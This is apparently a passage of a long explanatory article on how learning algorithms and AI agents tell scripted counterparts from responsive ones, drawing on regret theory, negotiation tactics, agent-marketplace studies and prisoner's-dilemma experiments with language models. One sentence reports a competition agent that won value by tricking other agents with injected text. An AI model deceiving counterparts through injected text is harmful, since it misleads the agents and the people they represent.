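Computer scientists have asked how well a learner can do without a list of possible opponents. In the bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only the loss that follows. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) compares two kinds of adversary, meaning whatever sets the losses, hostile or not. An oblivious adversary is a fixed script that ignores the learner's earlier actions, while an adaptive adversary can take all of them into account.

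The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret, which is how much worse it did than the best single action would have done. The standard calculation changes the learner's actions but keeps the adversary's moves the same. Arora and colleagues object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the learner takes one set of actions and the adversary reacts to another. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's result with the result it would have had if the adversary had reacted to the alternative actions.

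Tit for tat shows the difference between ordinary regret and policy regret. An agent that cooperates with it for ten rounds earns 30 points. Ordinary regret is calculated as if the counterpart would have cooperated every round whatever the agent did, so always defecting would have earned 50 and the agent's regret is 20. But tit for tat would have retaliated, and always defecting would have earned 14, so the agent has no policy regret. An agent that defects in all ten rounds has no ordinary regret, because defecting was the better reply to each of the counterpart's moves, but its policy regret is 16, because always cooperating would have earned 30 rather than 14. An agent that minimises ordinary regret will therefore learn to behave as if every counterpart were a fixed script.

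No learner can keep its policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that penalizes the learner for opening with a particular action. The learner loses nothing in the first round. In every later round, it loses 1 if it opened with that action and 0 if it didn't, whatever it does now. If the learner opens with that action with probability p, it loses about pT on average over T rounds, while a different opening would have lost nothing. When there are only two actions, the learner must open with one of them with probability at least 1/2, so there is always an adversary that makes it lose at least about half a point a round on average. The learner can't undo its first move or find out later what the other opening would have led to.

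Another of their adversaries copies the learner's calculations. EXP3, a popular algorithm for bandit problems, keeps a probability for each action and adjusts it as losses come in. The adversary works out the same probabilities and gives each action a loss proportional to its probability. This drives the algorithm towards picking all its actions equally often, and its losses do not taper off. Repeating any one action would have brought a smaller and smaller loss per round.

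The learner can do better if the adversary reacts only to the learner's last few actions. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a block of rounds and treat the block's average loss as a single result. If the adversary remembers m earlier actions and the block is longer than m rounds, the first m rounds may still reflect the learner's previous actions, but the rest show how the adversary responds to the current one. The learner doesn't need to know m. When block length grows in proportion to T^(1/3), policy regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

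The bound shrinks slowly as the number of rounds grows. For two actions and an adversary that remembers one earlier action, its main term is 0.43 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.04 after a million, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. This guarantee is of little use to an agent that exchanges 20 messages with a seller, although most sellers will be easier to learn about than the worst case.

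Blocks are still useful in short tests because they can reveal responses that single probes miss, such as those of tit for two tats and learning tit-for-tat. The agent should toss a coin once per block instead of once per round.

A better algorithm wouldn't learn much faster in the worst case. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that T^(2/3) is the slowest growth in policy regret that any learner can guarantee. The paper also shows that low ordinary regret and low policy regret can be incompatible. In its example, a player earns 1/2 for repeating an action it has just played twice and 1 for switching to another, but after a switch it earns 0 in the next round whatever it does. Over time, switching earns no more than repeating the same action. A player that keeps repeating still has high ordinary regret, because switching in any given round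 would have earned twice as much in that round.

They find no such conflict when two self-interested players both use stable learning algorithms, whose choices change little when the other player's last few moves change. In that case, low ordinary regret also means low policy regret. But a stable player hardly reacts to recent moves, so in the short run it is close to a fixed script, unlike tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

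### Trying out whole strategies

An agent can also test strategies instead of single moves. In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo contrast a driver choosing a route to work with an airline setting a fare. The driver's choice has a negligible effect on future traffic, but the airline's fare can change what its competitors charge. An agent in the airline's position has to follow a strategy for a while to learn its effects.

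One method starts with a list of strategies, called experts. It sometimes picks one at random, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff so far. It follows the chosen strategy for a whole phase, and each strategy's phases get longer the more often the method has used it. Longer phases let it learn what a strategy earns even if the environment moves in cycles of unknown length. Against tit for tat, an agent that tested two strategies this way would find that always cooperating averages close to 3 points a round and always defecting averages close to 1.

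Against grim trigger, the first phase of defection would ruin every later phase of cooperation. De Farias and Megiddo call such errors fatal mistakes, and observe that in some environments any learning algorithm must make them. They therefore define a strategy's value as the average payoff it can secure from any point on, whatever has happened before, rather than what it would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start. By that standard, cooperating with grim trigger is worth nothing, since the agent may already have defected once. The method is guaranteed to do at least as well in the long run as the best strategy on its list, but only by this weaker standard.

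An agent also has to choose how often to test. If it does all its testing at the beginning, it needs relatively few rounds but won't notice if the counterpart's owner later changes the program. Testing less and less often has the same weakness to a lesser degree. An agent that keeps testing at a constant low rate can track such changes, but its average payoff will stay slightly below the best possible.

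### What counts as a short memory

Testing in blocks works only if the effects of earlier blocks wear off, and a counterpart's short memory doesn't guarantee that. Grim trigger can run on a memory of one round, by cooperating only if both players cooperated in the last round. After the agent's first defection, the program defects, and it then keeps defecting because its own previous move was a defection. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, make the general point that a player who remembers only the last k rounds can use its own actions as reminders of anything that happened earlier.

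Blocki and colleagues consider players who start afresh at regular intervals. Their example is a hospital that audits how a series of temporary employees use patient records. Each employee adapts to the audits, then leaves, and the next one arrives knowing nothing about them. A support bot that begins every conversation with a blank memory is similar. An agent could probe it in one conversation and use the results in the next, as long as the company doesn't keep a record of its customers' behaviour. But learning isn't always practical. Blocki and colleagues also show that when players can't see each other's actions directly, no efficient algorithm can minimise regret in all such games unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

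*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2012 version of policy regret, which compares the learner with a player who repeats one action forever. The paper's "repeated policy regret" compares the learner with players who respond to the history and can change strategy over time. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and get 0.2 points each, while two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 each. The tit-for-tat players' average repeated policy regret shrinks to zero, although their average ordinary regret doesn't.

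The new regret can be kept low only if the comparison strategy does not change too fast and neither it nor the opponents have perfect recall. Liu and colleagues make the second condition precise by requiring the influence of past rounds to fade exponentially. This excludes grim trigger, whose own defections keep it defecting, and it lets a learner ignore all but the recent past. But even a short memory can raise the regret bound sharply. With two players who have two moves each, a round has four possible outcomes, so each extra round of memory multiplies the main term in one algorithm's bound by four.

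### Finding a live partner by touch

In all this theory, only one party does the testing. A series of psychology experiments examined what happens when both do. According to *PCE simulation toolkit* (2023), the experiments were inspired by a study in which Murray and Trevarthen showed infants their mothers on live video and then in a recording from an earlier session. The recording, a fixed script with the mother's face and movements, distressed the infants.

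In *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) removed the face and nearly every other cue. Lenay and Stewart (2012) describe the set-up in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*. Ten pairs of blindfolded people took part, with the two partners in separate rooms. Each person used a computer mouse to move along an invisible line, 600 pixels long, whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever they touched something on the line, a device stimulated one of their fingers in the same way, whatever they had touched. There were three things to find: the partner, an object that never moved, and a lure that stayed exactly 50 pixels from the partner and so copied the partner's every movement. The only difference between the partner and the lure was that both people felt the contact when a participant touched the partner, but only the participant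 felt it when they touched the lure.

The participants had to click when they thought they had met their partner. Most of the clicks were right, but the reason was unexpected.

| | Partner | Moving lure | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of contacts | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to contacts | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

The bottom row shows how readily people clicked after touching each thing. They recognised the fixed object and mostly ignored it, but they clicked at least as readily after touching the lure as after touching their partner. Individual participants couldn't tell the lure from the partner. They clicked on the partner more often because they met the partner more often.

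Lenay and Stewart explain this by how people search. Someone who touches an object tends to turn back and cross it again. When two partners touch, both feel it and turn back, so they keep meeting. When a participant touches the lure, only that participant turns back, because the partner has felt nothing and carries on, taking the lure along. Contact with a responsive partner therefore lasts, even though neither person has recognised the other.

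Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) note in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* that someone clicking at random moments would have had much the same success as the players in the earlier experiment. They ran a version in which 17 pairs worked as teams, with instructions to help each other and one click per person in each one-minute trial. These players did distinguish their partner from the lure and the fixed object. The chance of a click after a single contact was 1.17% for the partner, 0.65% for the lure and 0.20% for the fixed object. Still, most of their success came from the interaction itself. About 73% of all contacts were with the partner, so random clicking would have been right about 73% of the time, compared with 88% for the players' clicks.

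Success also tended to be mutual, with both players clicking correctly in 131 trials and only one doing so in 76. In trials where both were right, Froese and colleagues found more turn-taking in the ten seconds before a click, with one player moving while the other stayed still. Lerique (2022), in *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses*, analyses the team version as an assurance game, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does too.

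People could also learn to recognise their partner if they could keep count of their encounters. Lenay and Stewart gave each of the three things its own sound and asked 20 participants to say afterwards which sound belonged to which. By the fourth two-minute session, 85% identified the partner correctly, even though the lure now replayed movements the partner had made in an earlier session. Froese and colleagues object that participants could have done this just by noticing which of the two moving things they heard more often. That is a fair objection to a theory of how people perceive each other, but an agent could use the same method. If its counterparts have stable account names or addresses, it can keep a tally for each and see which ones its exchanges continue with.

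The method depends on both parties acting. Lenay and Stewart point out that if one participant stays still, the other cannot distinguish them from the fixed object. Similarly, two software agents that each wait for the other to make the first concession will look like fixed scripts to each other, even if both are ready to reciprocate.

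## Telling a timed concession from an answer in negotiation

A haggling agent has to bid in every round, so it can probe the other party just by varying its bids. To interpret the replies, it needs some idea of how bargaining programs choose their offers. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) sets out rules that such programs can follow. It draws on a British Telecom process in which software agents for different departments and outside firms bargained over services such as vetting a new customer.

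### Schedules and imitators

A time-dependent tactic concedes on a schedule. If a seller's price can range from a floor, min, to a ceiling, max, its price at time t is

price = min + (1 − α) × (max − min), where α = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β)

α is the share of the range that the seller has given up. It starts at κ, which sets the opening price, and reaches 1 at the deadline, T, when the price reaches the floor. The pace depends on β. If β is 1, the price falls steadily. If β is below 1, the price hardly moves until the deadline is close, which negotiators call a Boulware tactic. If β is above 1, the seller gives up most of the range early. The formula doesn't use the buyer's bids, so a seller that follows it is a fixed script.

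A behaviour-dependent tactic imitates the other side's concessions. One version copies them in dollars:

next price = last price − (buyer's latest bid − buyer's previous bid)

Another copies them in percentage terms:

next price = last price × (buyer's previous bid ÷ buyer's latest bid)

In both versions the price stays between the seller's floor and ceiling. Both are bargaining equivalents of tit for tat, and Faratin and colleagues call them that.

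They also describe a third family, which concedes as some resource runs out. For example, a seller's price might fall as other buyers drop out or as the exchange of messages gets longer. Such a seller reacts to how many messages the buyer sends but not to how generous the buyer's offers are, so for reciprocity it is also a fixed script.

Designers have good reasons to use schedules. Faratin and colleagues ran the tactics against one another in 200 simulated settings with long deadlines, and those that conceded at a fairly steady rate earned the most on average. Imitators came close behind, and could at best equal the top tactic. The researchers had expected Boulware tactics to do best. These got good prices when they closed a deal, but they closed far fewer deals than the others.

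### Holding still for one round

Suppose a seller starts at $100 and takes ten rounds to reach its floor of $60. With β = 1 and κ = 0, its price drops by $4 a round whatever the buyer bids. A buyer opens at $40 and raises its bid by $4 a round. Each raise appears to earn an equal concession, and a seller that copied the buyer's moves in dollars would produce exactly the same log. The two sellers behave identically until the buyer repeats its bid in round 3, when the first seller still drops its price by $4 and the copying seller holds.

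| Round | Buyer's bid | Timed seller's price | Imitating seller's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | $40 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $44 | $96 | $96 |
| 2 | $48 | $92 | $92 |
| 3 | $48 | $88 | $92 |
| 4 | $52 | $84 | $88 |

The timed seller still drops $4, and the imitating seller doesn't move.

The pause delays the purchase by at most one round. If the buyer had raised its bid every round, it would have bought from either seller at $72 in round 8. After the pause, the imitating seller still sells at $72, but in round 9, while the timed seller sells at $68 in round 8. Once the buyer has recognised the timed seller, it can get a lower price by making no more raises and accepting $60 in round 10. This wouldn't work with the imitating seller, whose price would stay at $92.

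A buyer can test a seller without appearing to stop bargaining by varying the size of its raises. If it raises its offer by $2 in one round and $6 in the next, a seller that imitates it drops its price by $2 and then $6, while a seller timed to drop $4 each round does so regardless of the raises.

An agent can detect the percentage version of imitation differently, by checking whether the buyer's bid multiplied by the seller's price stays constant. In the example, the product starts at 40 × 100 = 4,000. It stays there when the buyer raises the bid to $44 and the seller drops the price to $90.91, and again when the bid rises to $48 and the price falls to $83.33. The two sides meet at the square root of 4,000, or about $63. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings use this relation in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents* to work out in advance whether the bargaining will end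 in a deal.

This rule is also bad for sellers. The buyer first raised its offer by $4, and the seller responded by lowering its price by $9.09, because the same percentage of a higher number is more money. Faratin and colleagues noticed that buyers did better than sellers in their simulations, suspected this rule was the cause, and found that the gap narrowed when they removed the imitating tactics.

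Sierra and colleagues say an agent can "easily" guess whether its opponent is playing tit for tat by making a few random offers at the start and examining the responses. That is true of the two sellers in the table, but real sellers may be noisier, less steady or a mixture of the two types.

### Noise, deadlines and mixed tactics

Faratin and colleagues added randomness to one of their imitating tactics to help stuck negotiations. Suppose chance shifts each seller's price by a whole number of dollars, from $4 down to $4 up, with all nine shifts equally likely. When the buyer pauses, the timed seller's price now falls by $0 to $8, while the imitating seller's price can move anywhere from $4 up to $4 down. A fall of $0 to $4 is equally likely from either seller, so it doesn't help the buyer tell them apart. This happens five times in nine, and any other result identifies the seller. The buyer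 would need four pauses to reduce the chance of still not knowing to about 10%.

An imitator may also react late or only partly. Some of the tactics copy a move from several rounds ago, so the buyer has to keep watching after the pause. Others average several past moves. A seller that averaged the buyer's last four raises would respond to one pause by lowering its price by $3 instead of $4, and would keep lowering it by $3 until the pause was no longer among those four moves. A buyer that expected the price to stop falling would mistake this seller for a script.

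A deadline can make a timed seller look responsive. With β = 0.2, its price falls by only $1.25 over the first five rounds and then by more than $16 in the last one. If the buyer pauses early on, the price barely moves, just as an imitator's would. But it also barely moves when the buyer raises its bid, whereas an imitator's would fall. The buyer therefore has to compare the seller's response to a pause with its response to a higher bid.

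With β = 5, the price falls by $25 in the first round, $3.75 in the second and $2.45 in the third. A buyer that paused in round 3 could easily think the seller had conceded less in response. Pausing in several randomly chosen rounds guards against this mistake, for the reasons given in the last section.

Close to the deadline, even a responsive seller may cut its price whatever the buyer does, because it would rather sell cheaply than not at all. Late concessions are therefore weak evidence that the seller is following a fixed schedule. Waiting for them is also risky, because a buyer holding out for the seller's lowest price may lose the deal. In the model that Faratin and colleagues use, each party keeps its deadline private and leaves when it passes.

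Mixed tactics are harder to judge. A program can average the prices from several tactics, weighting some more than others, and one of the paper's examples gives a time-based tactic three times the weight of imitation. Suppose the $100 seller uses those weights. As long as the buyer raises its bid by $4 a round, the price follows the schedule exactly. When the buyer pauses in round 3, the schedule gives $88 and imitation gives $92, so the seller asks $89. The price has fallen by $3 instead of $4 because the seller does respond to the buyer.

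But the seller's response barely changes the price. If the buyer raises its bid again in round 4, the price falls to $84.25, only 25 cents above the schedule. If the buyer never raises its bid, the price stays within about $1.33 of the schedule and ends at $61.33. A buyer that paused in round 3, correctly concluded that the seller was responsive, and went back to raising its bid by $4 a round would pay about $68, nearly $7 more than it needed to. It should have estimated how much its concessions would lower the price over the whole negotiation, which it can't do from a single pause.

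The weights can also change during a negotiation. Faratin and colleagues describe agents that at first respond mainly to the other side's behaviour, then give more weight to the time remaining as it runs out. A probe in round 2 would show that such a seller was responsive, but that result would be out of date by round 9.

### Predicting a counterpart from a few exchanges

Negotiation researchers have written a lot about opponent modelling, which means inferring what the other party is like from its offers. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys about two decades of this work. Baarslag and colleagues point out that an agent that doesn't adapt becomes predictable once others have seen enough of its behaviour, and that they can then exploit it, as the buyer who waits for $60 exploits the timed seller. People may exchange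 as few as ten bids in a negotiation, but Baarslag and colleagues note that software agents may exchange thousands in less than a minute. With a counterpart that fast, even a test that takes hundreds of rounds is feasible.

A model can predict a counterpart's behaviour without knowing what that behaviour depends on. For example, as long as the buyer raises its bid by $4 every round, the model could predict every price correctly without distinguishing the timed seller from the imitator.

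In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well an agent can predict an unfamiliar agent, using 91 agents that student teams had entered in a university hackathon in December 2025. The agents all used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but they differed in their prompts, their control logic and the fixed rules that some of them fell back on. They played 4,921 games, in which two agents either divided a sum of money that could lose value with each round of delay or haggled over the price of an item.

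The predictor received up to 16 complete earlier games by the agent it was predicting, along with decisions by 13 other language-model agents. It predicted either whether that agent would accept the current offer or what that agent would offer next. The researchers ran the game so far through a small language model, discarded its answer, and fed its internal activations, along with the offers and the rules of the game, into a second model designed for tables of data.

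The accept-or-reject predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to an offer the agent accepted than to one it rejected. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| | No earlier games | 16 earlier games |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a sum | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Haggling over a price | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly for a prediction gave scores six to seven points lower after 16 games. Predictions of the next offer in the division game were typically off by $473 on a sum of $10,000.

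These predictions are useful, but in haggling most of their accuracy came from the situation rather than the individual agent. When Shapira and colleagues removed the label that marked which decisions were the agent's own, one version's haggling score fell only from 0.826 to 0.817. When they removed the offers and other game data, it fell to 0.615. The label mattered more in the division game, where removing it lowered the score by about five points. So in haggling the predictor had mostly learned how agents in general respond to a given offer, not whether a particular agent would answer a concession.

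A buyer would also struggle to collect evidence from sixteen complete negotiations with a stranger. The students' haggling games lasted an average of 2.6 rounds, which is barely long enough for one pause.

### What agents do when they bargain with each other

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, and the agents then bargained in a Slack channel for a week without consulting anyone. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

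In that market every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. Anthropic also ran three versions that didn't count, and in two of them each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. Yet employees rated the deals Haiku made for them just as fair as the ones Opus made.

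An Opus agent selling a broken folding bike asked for about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. When Haiku represented the same seller, the same buyer got the bike for $38. A seller that always proposed the midpoint would seem to reciprocate while rewarding buyers for offering less. Under that rule, a $45 bid would have brought the price down to $60. We can't tell from one sale whether the agent was following such a rule.

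*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulations behind the losses that Stanford HAI reported. Nine models haggled over real products such as cars and electronics, with budgets from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. The choice of seller model affected discounts much more than the choice of buyer model. With GPT-3.5 as seller, average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, but with GPT-3.5 as buyer, they varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller.

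Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it, and their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller than that of buyers with the tightest budgets. A seller that had just cut its price might mistake such an acceptance for a response to the cut, even though the buyer's budget explained most of it.

The other habit was to keep pressing for a lower price after the seller had named its lowest, sometimes until the 30-round limit ended the talks. Zhu and colleagues found this mostly among weaker models with low budgets. These buyers were treating a fixed position as if more pressure would move it. (A seller can lie about its lowest price, so some persistence is reasonable, but not 30 rounds of it.)

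*PieArena* (2026) tested frontier agents on negotiation cases from business schools and found that they perform at the level of MBA students. The cruder mistakes agents made in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest ones negotiate today.

In the MIT negotiation competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), people wrote different prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a rental contract and a job. The final count was more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

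Agents with warm prompts reached agreement more often but got less out of each agreement. Agents with dominant prompts got more when they made a deal. One contestant told its agent to use "ruthless tactics", and other agents walked away from it so often that it gained little. Another agent did well at claiming value by tricking its counterparts with injected text, which a later section covers.

The walkouts are evidence that these counterparts reacted to how the agent behaved. A seller on a timer would reach $60 in round 10 whether the buyer was rude or polite. But a counterpart that leaves when insulted may still refuse to respond to a price concession. One that stays may have no better option. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may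 keep negotiating however badly the other treats it.

In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on the prices agents got, after Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The two results are hard to compare because the models, goods and instructions all differed.

None of these studies tested whether an agent could detect a script. Project Deal, the simulations by Zhu and colleagues and the MIT competition had language models on both sides, and none added a seller whose concessions followed a timer to see whether buyers would stop raising their bids. Some of the students' agents did fall back on fixed rules, but Shapira and colleagues' predictor only observed them and could not vary bids to test them. Opus may have got better prices than Haiku because it was better at noticing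 which of its moves the other side responded to, or because it asked for more and conceded less, and either explanation would fit the same price differences.

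## How well language models recognise who responds to them

Researchers often use the iterated prisoner's dilemma to test whether a language model can recognise a scripted opponent. They write the opponent's program, so they know whether it responds to the model's moves and can check the model's conclusion. In the DeepSeek-R1 experiment described earlier, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube also read the model's belief about its opponent while the model was still reasoning.

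### Reading a belief sentence by sentence

The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It played 250 games, 50 against each of the five strategies. Every game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt mentioned only a 70% chance of another round. It also included the payoffs (the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0) and both players' moves in the last ten rounds, but not the name of the game.

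The researchers split the model's reasoning in each round into sentences. After each sentence they asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the opponent was playing, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those after all of it. Guessing would identify the opponent 20% of the time.

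| Opponent | Identified before reasoning | Identified after | Probability of best move before | Probability of best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model learned to recognise an opponent that always cooperated and then exploited it. Its average probability of defecting rose from 60% in the first ten rounds to 98% in the last ten. Only defecting could confirm that the opponent would cooperate regardless, and the model's frequent defections provided that evidence, whether or not they were a deliberate test.

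Against an opponent that played at random, the model usually named the wrong strategy but still made the best move 87% of the time. Defecting is the best reply to random play, and this model tends to defect when it is uncertain. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a model has identified its opponent's strategy.

The 88% for grim trigger is also misleadingly high because the score depends on the best move in the current round, which is defection once the opponent has begun its permanent retaliation. A model that defected in all 30 rounds would make the best move in 29 of them but finish with 34 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned 90.

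Tit for tat is the only one of the five strategies that keeps rewarding cooperation after a defection. Reasoning made the model play worse only against tit for tat, where it halved the probability of the best move.

### How a wrong belief confirms itself

The model's difficulty in recognising tit for tat starts with its own defections. Tit for tat answers each one with a defection, and both players may soon be defecting every round. After ten such rounds, the record in the prompt is the same as it would be against always defect, or against a grim trigger that has begun retaliating. The model increasingly concluded that it was facing always defect, so it defected again, and the defection that followed seemed to confirm its conclusion. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, its average belief that it was facing tit for tat fell from 56% to 43%, and its average probability of defecting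 rose from 55% to 73%. These averages combine games in which the model was confident it was facing tit for tat with games in which it had nearly ruled that out.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out that a wrong answer isn't always a reasoning error, because ten rounds of history can fit several strategies. But the model could have found out which one it faced by cooperating for two rounds. With a 70% chance of another round, this loses 1.7 points if the opponent never cooperates again and gains about 3.7 if the opponent plays tit for tat, so it is worth trying if the chance of tit for tat is above about 32%.

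In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that the model ended with the wrong identification, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in that round's reasoning. In one example, its confidence in tit for tat was close to 100% from about the 50th sentence to the 67th, where the model returned to one of its own earlier defections in its reasoning. It had lost that confidence eight sentences later. The 94.6% is less striking than it sounds, because the model's first guess was tit for tat about half the time and its belief swung widely after that. Still, it shows that the model easily thought of the right answer but struggled to keep it.

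The researchers also decoded words from the model's internal activity. In round 17 of a game against tit for tat, they decoded "exploit" 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the written reasoning mentioned exploitation. The model had briefly considered tit for tat, then became preoccupied with the idea that the opponent was punishing or exploiting it, and defected.

As the games went on, the model expressed confusion less often and grew more confident, whether its belief was right or wrong. Tirapongprasert and colleagues call this premature commitment. Once the model had misidentified its opponent, it rarely reconsidered.

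One possible remedy is to stop the agent from settling on one view of its opponent. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes an agent that infers the opponent's strategy afresh in every round. It draws one strategy at random from its current beliefs, simulates several replies to it, and plays the best. If such an agent gave tit for tat a 30% chance, it would act on that possibility in about three rounds out of ten, and its cooperation would produce new evidence. Its prompt also includes an instruction to give priority to the opponent's most recent consistent behaviour. That should help when somebody has changed the opponent's program, but recent behaviour is misleading during a long run of mutual defection.

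### Larger and newer models

A model with 14 billion parameters is small, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) gave twelve newer models the harder task of reconstructing a hidden game-playing program from its behaviour. The 75 hidden programs covered five games, including poker. In each of five rounds, a model received 20 recorded games and could write up to five opponents to probe the hidden program by playing against it. The model then submitted a program meant to make the same moves.

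GPT-5 did best in the standard set-up, closing 72% of the gap between a simple starting program's moves and the hidden program's, while the weakest model closed 34%. More reasoning and better tools helped. GPT-5.5's average remaining error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.15 in the standard set-up to 0.08 when it ran in OpenAI's Codex coding tool with high reasoning effort.

Being able to probe lowered DeepSeek v4 Pro's average error only from 0.26 to 0.20 and GPT-5's from 0.16 to 0.15, and GPT-5.4-mini and a mid-sized Gemma model gained almost nothing. The difference lay in how the models designed their probes. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that would survive for a long time, so that the hidden program would have to act in many situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often sent one that stood still.

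These models also abandoned good answers. Depending on the model, 16% to 55% of the final reconstructions were worse than an earlier version the same model had submitted. So small models aren't the only ones that reason themselves out of correct beliefs, though the stronger models did so least often.

Models with an imperfect reconstruction of the hidden program still beat it more often than models that knew only the rules. But Rahmani and colleagues used programs that don't change between games or hide their strategy, and each model saw 100 recorded games, whereas an agent haggling over a bicycle sees a handful of messages.

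*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measures how 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, react to an opponent instead of asking them what they believe about it. It counts how often each model cooperated just after its opponent cooperated, and how often it did so just after its opponent defected.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Difference |
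|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 71 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 8 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1 point |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −8 points |

The last column resembles r, the responsiveness of a player who reacts to the other's last move. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 plays almost like tit for tat, GPT-5 Nano is close to the always-defect strategy, and Llama 3.3 is slightly kinder to opponents that defect. But the figures come from games in which the two players influenced each other. Tit for tat copies a model's defections, so a long run of them can look like replies, as it did with the script that defected for ten rounds at a time. The true responsiveness of some models may therefore be lower.

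A model can also reciprocate without recognising whether its opponent responds to it. If it simply copies the opponent's last move, it treats always cooperate and tit for tat identically. Against an opponent that tosses a coin, copying earns an average of 2.25 points a round, while defecting every time earns 3.

The tenth round is more revealing because it was known to be the last, and nothing a model did in it could bring a response. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped completely in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, which means that much of its cooperation can't have come from calculating how the opponent would respond. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but notes that it may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

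These profiles may change with new model versions. Among OpenAI's smallest models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%, while the cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The individual figures for the most advanced models are rough because those models met each opponent only once per game.

Two other papers examine the steps between seeing an opponent's moves and answering them well. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses a repeated game of hide-and-seek and separately scores how well a model predicts the opponent's action, how well it chooses a reply, and the resulting payoff. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the paper to predict opponents' actions did better when it was told what kind of opponent it faced. Without that information, its gains varied by opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) asks models to state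 the other player's likely policy as a probability for each action. These probabilities can be used to predict the next move, but they can't represent how the other player's behaviour would change if the model's did.

### Why an adaptive agent invites extortion

An agent can recognise that a counterpart responds to it and still get an unfair deal. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can reward the other player for cooperating while keeping most of the benefit. They called this extortion. One such player chooses each move by chance, with odds that depend on the outcome of the last round.

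| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, the two average scores in a long game satisfy

extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (other player's score − 1)

where 1 is what each gets from mutual defection. If the other player always defects, both end up with 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the other player averages 21/11, or 1.91, and the extortioner averages 41/11, or 3.73. An agent that wants as many points as possible should therefore cooperate, even though the extortioner gains three times as much from this as the agent does.

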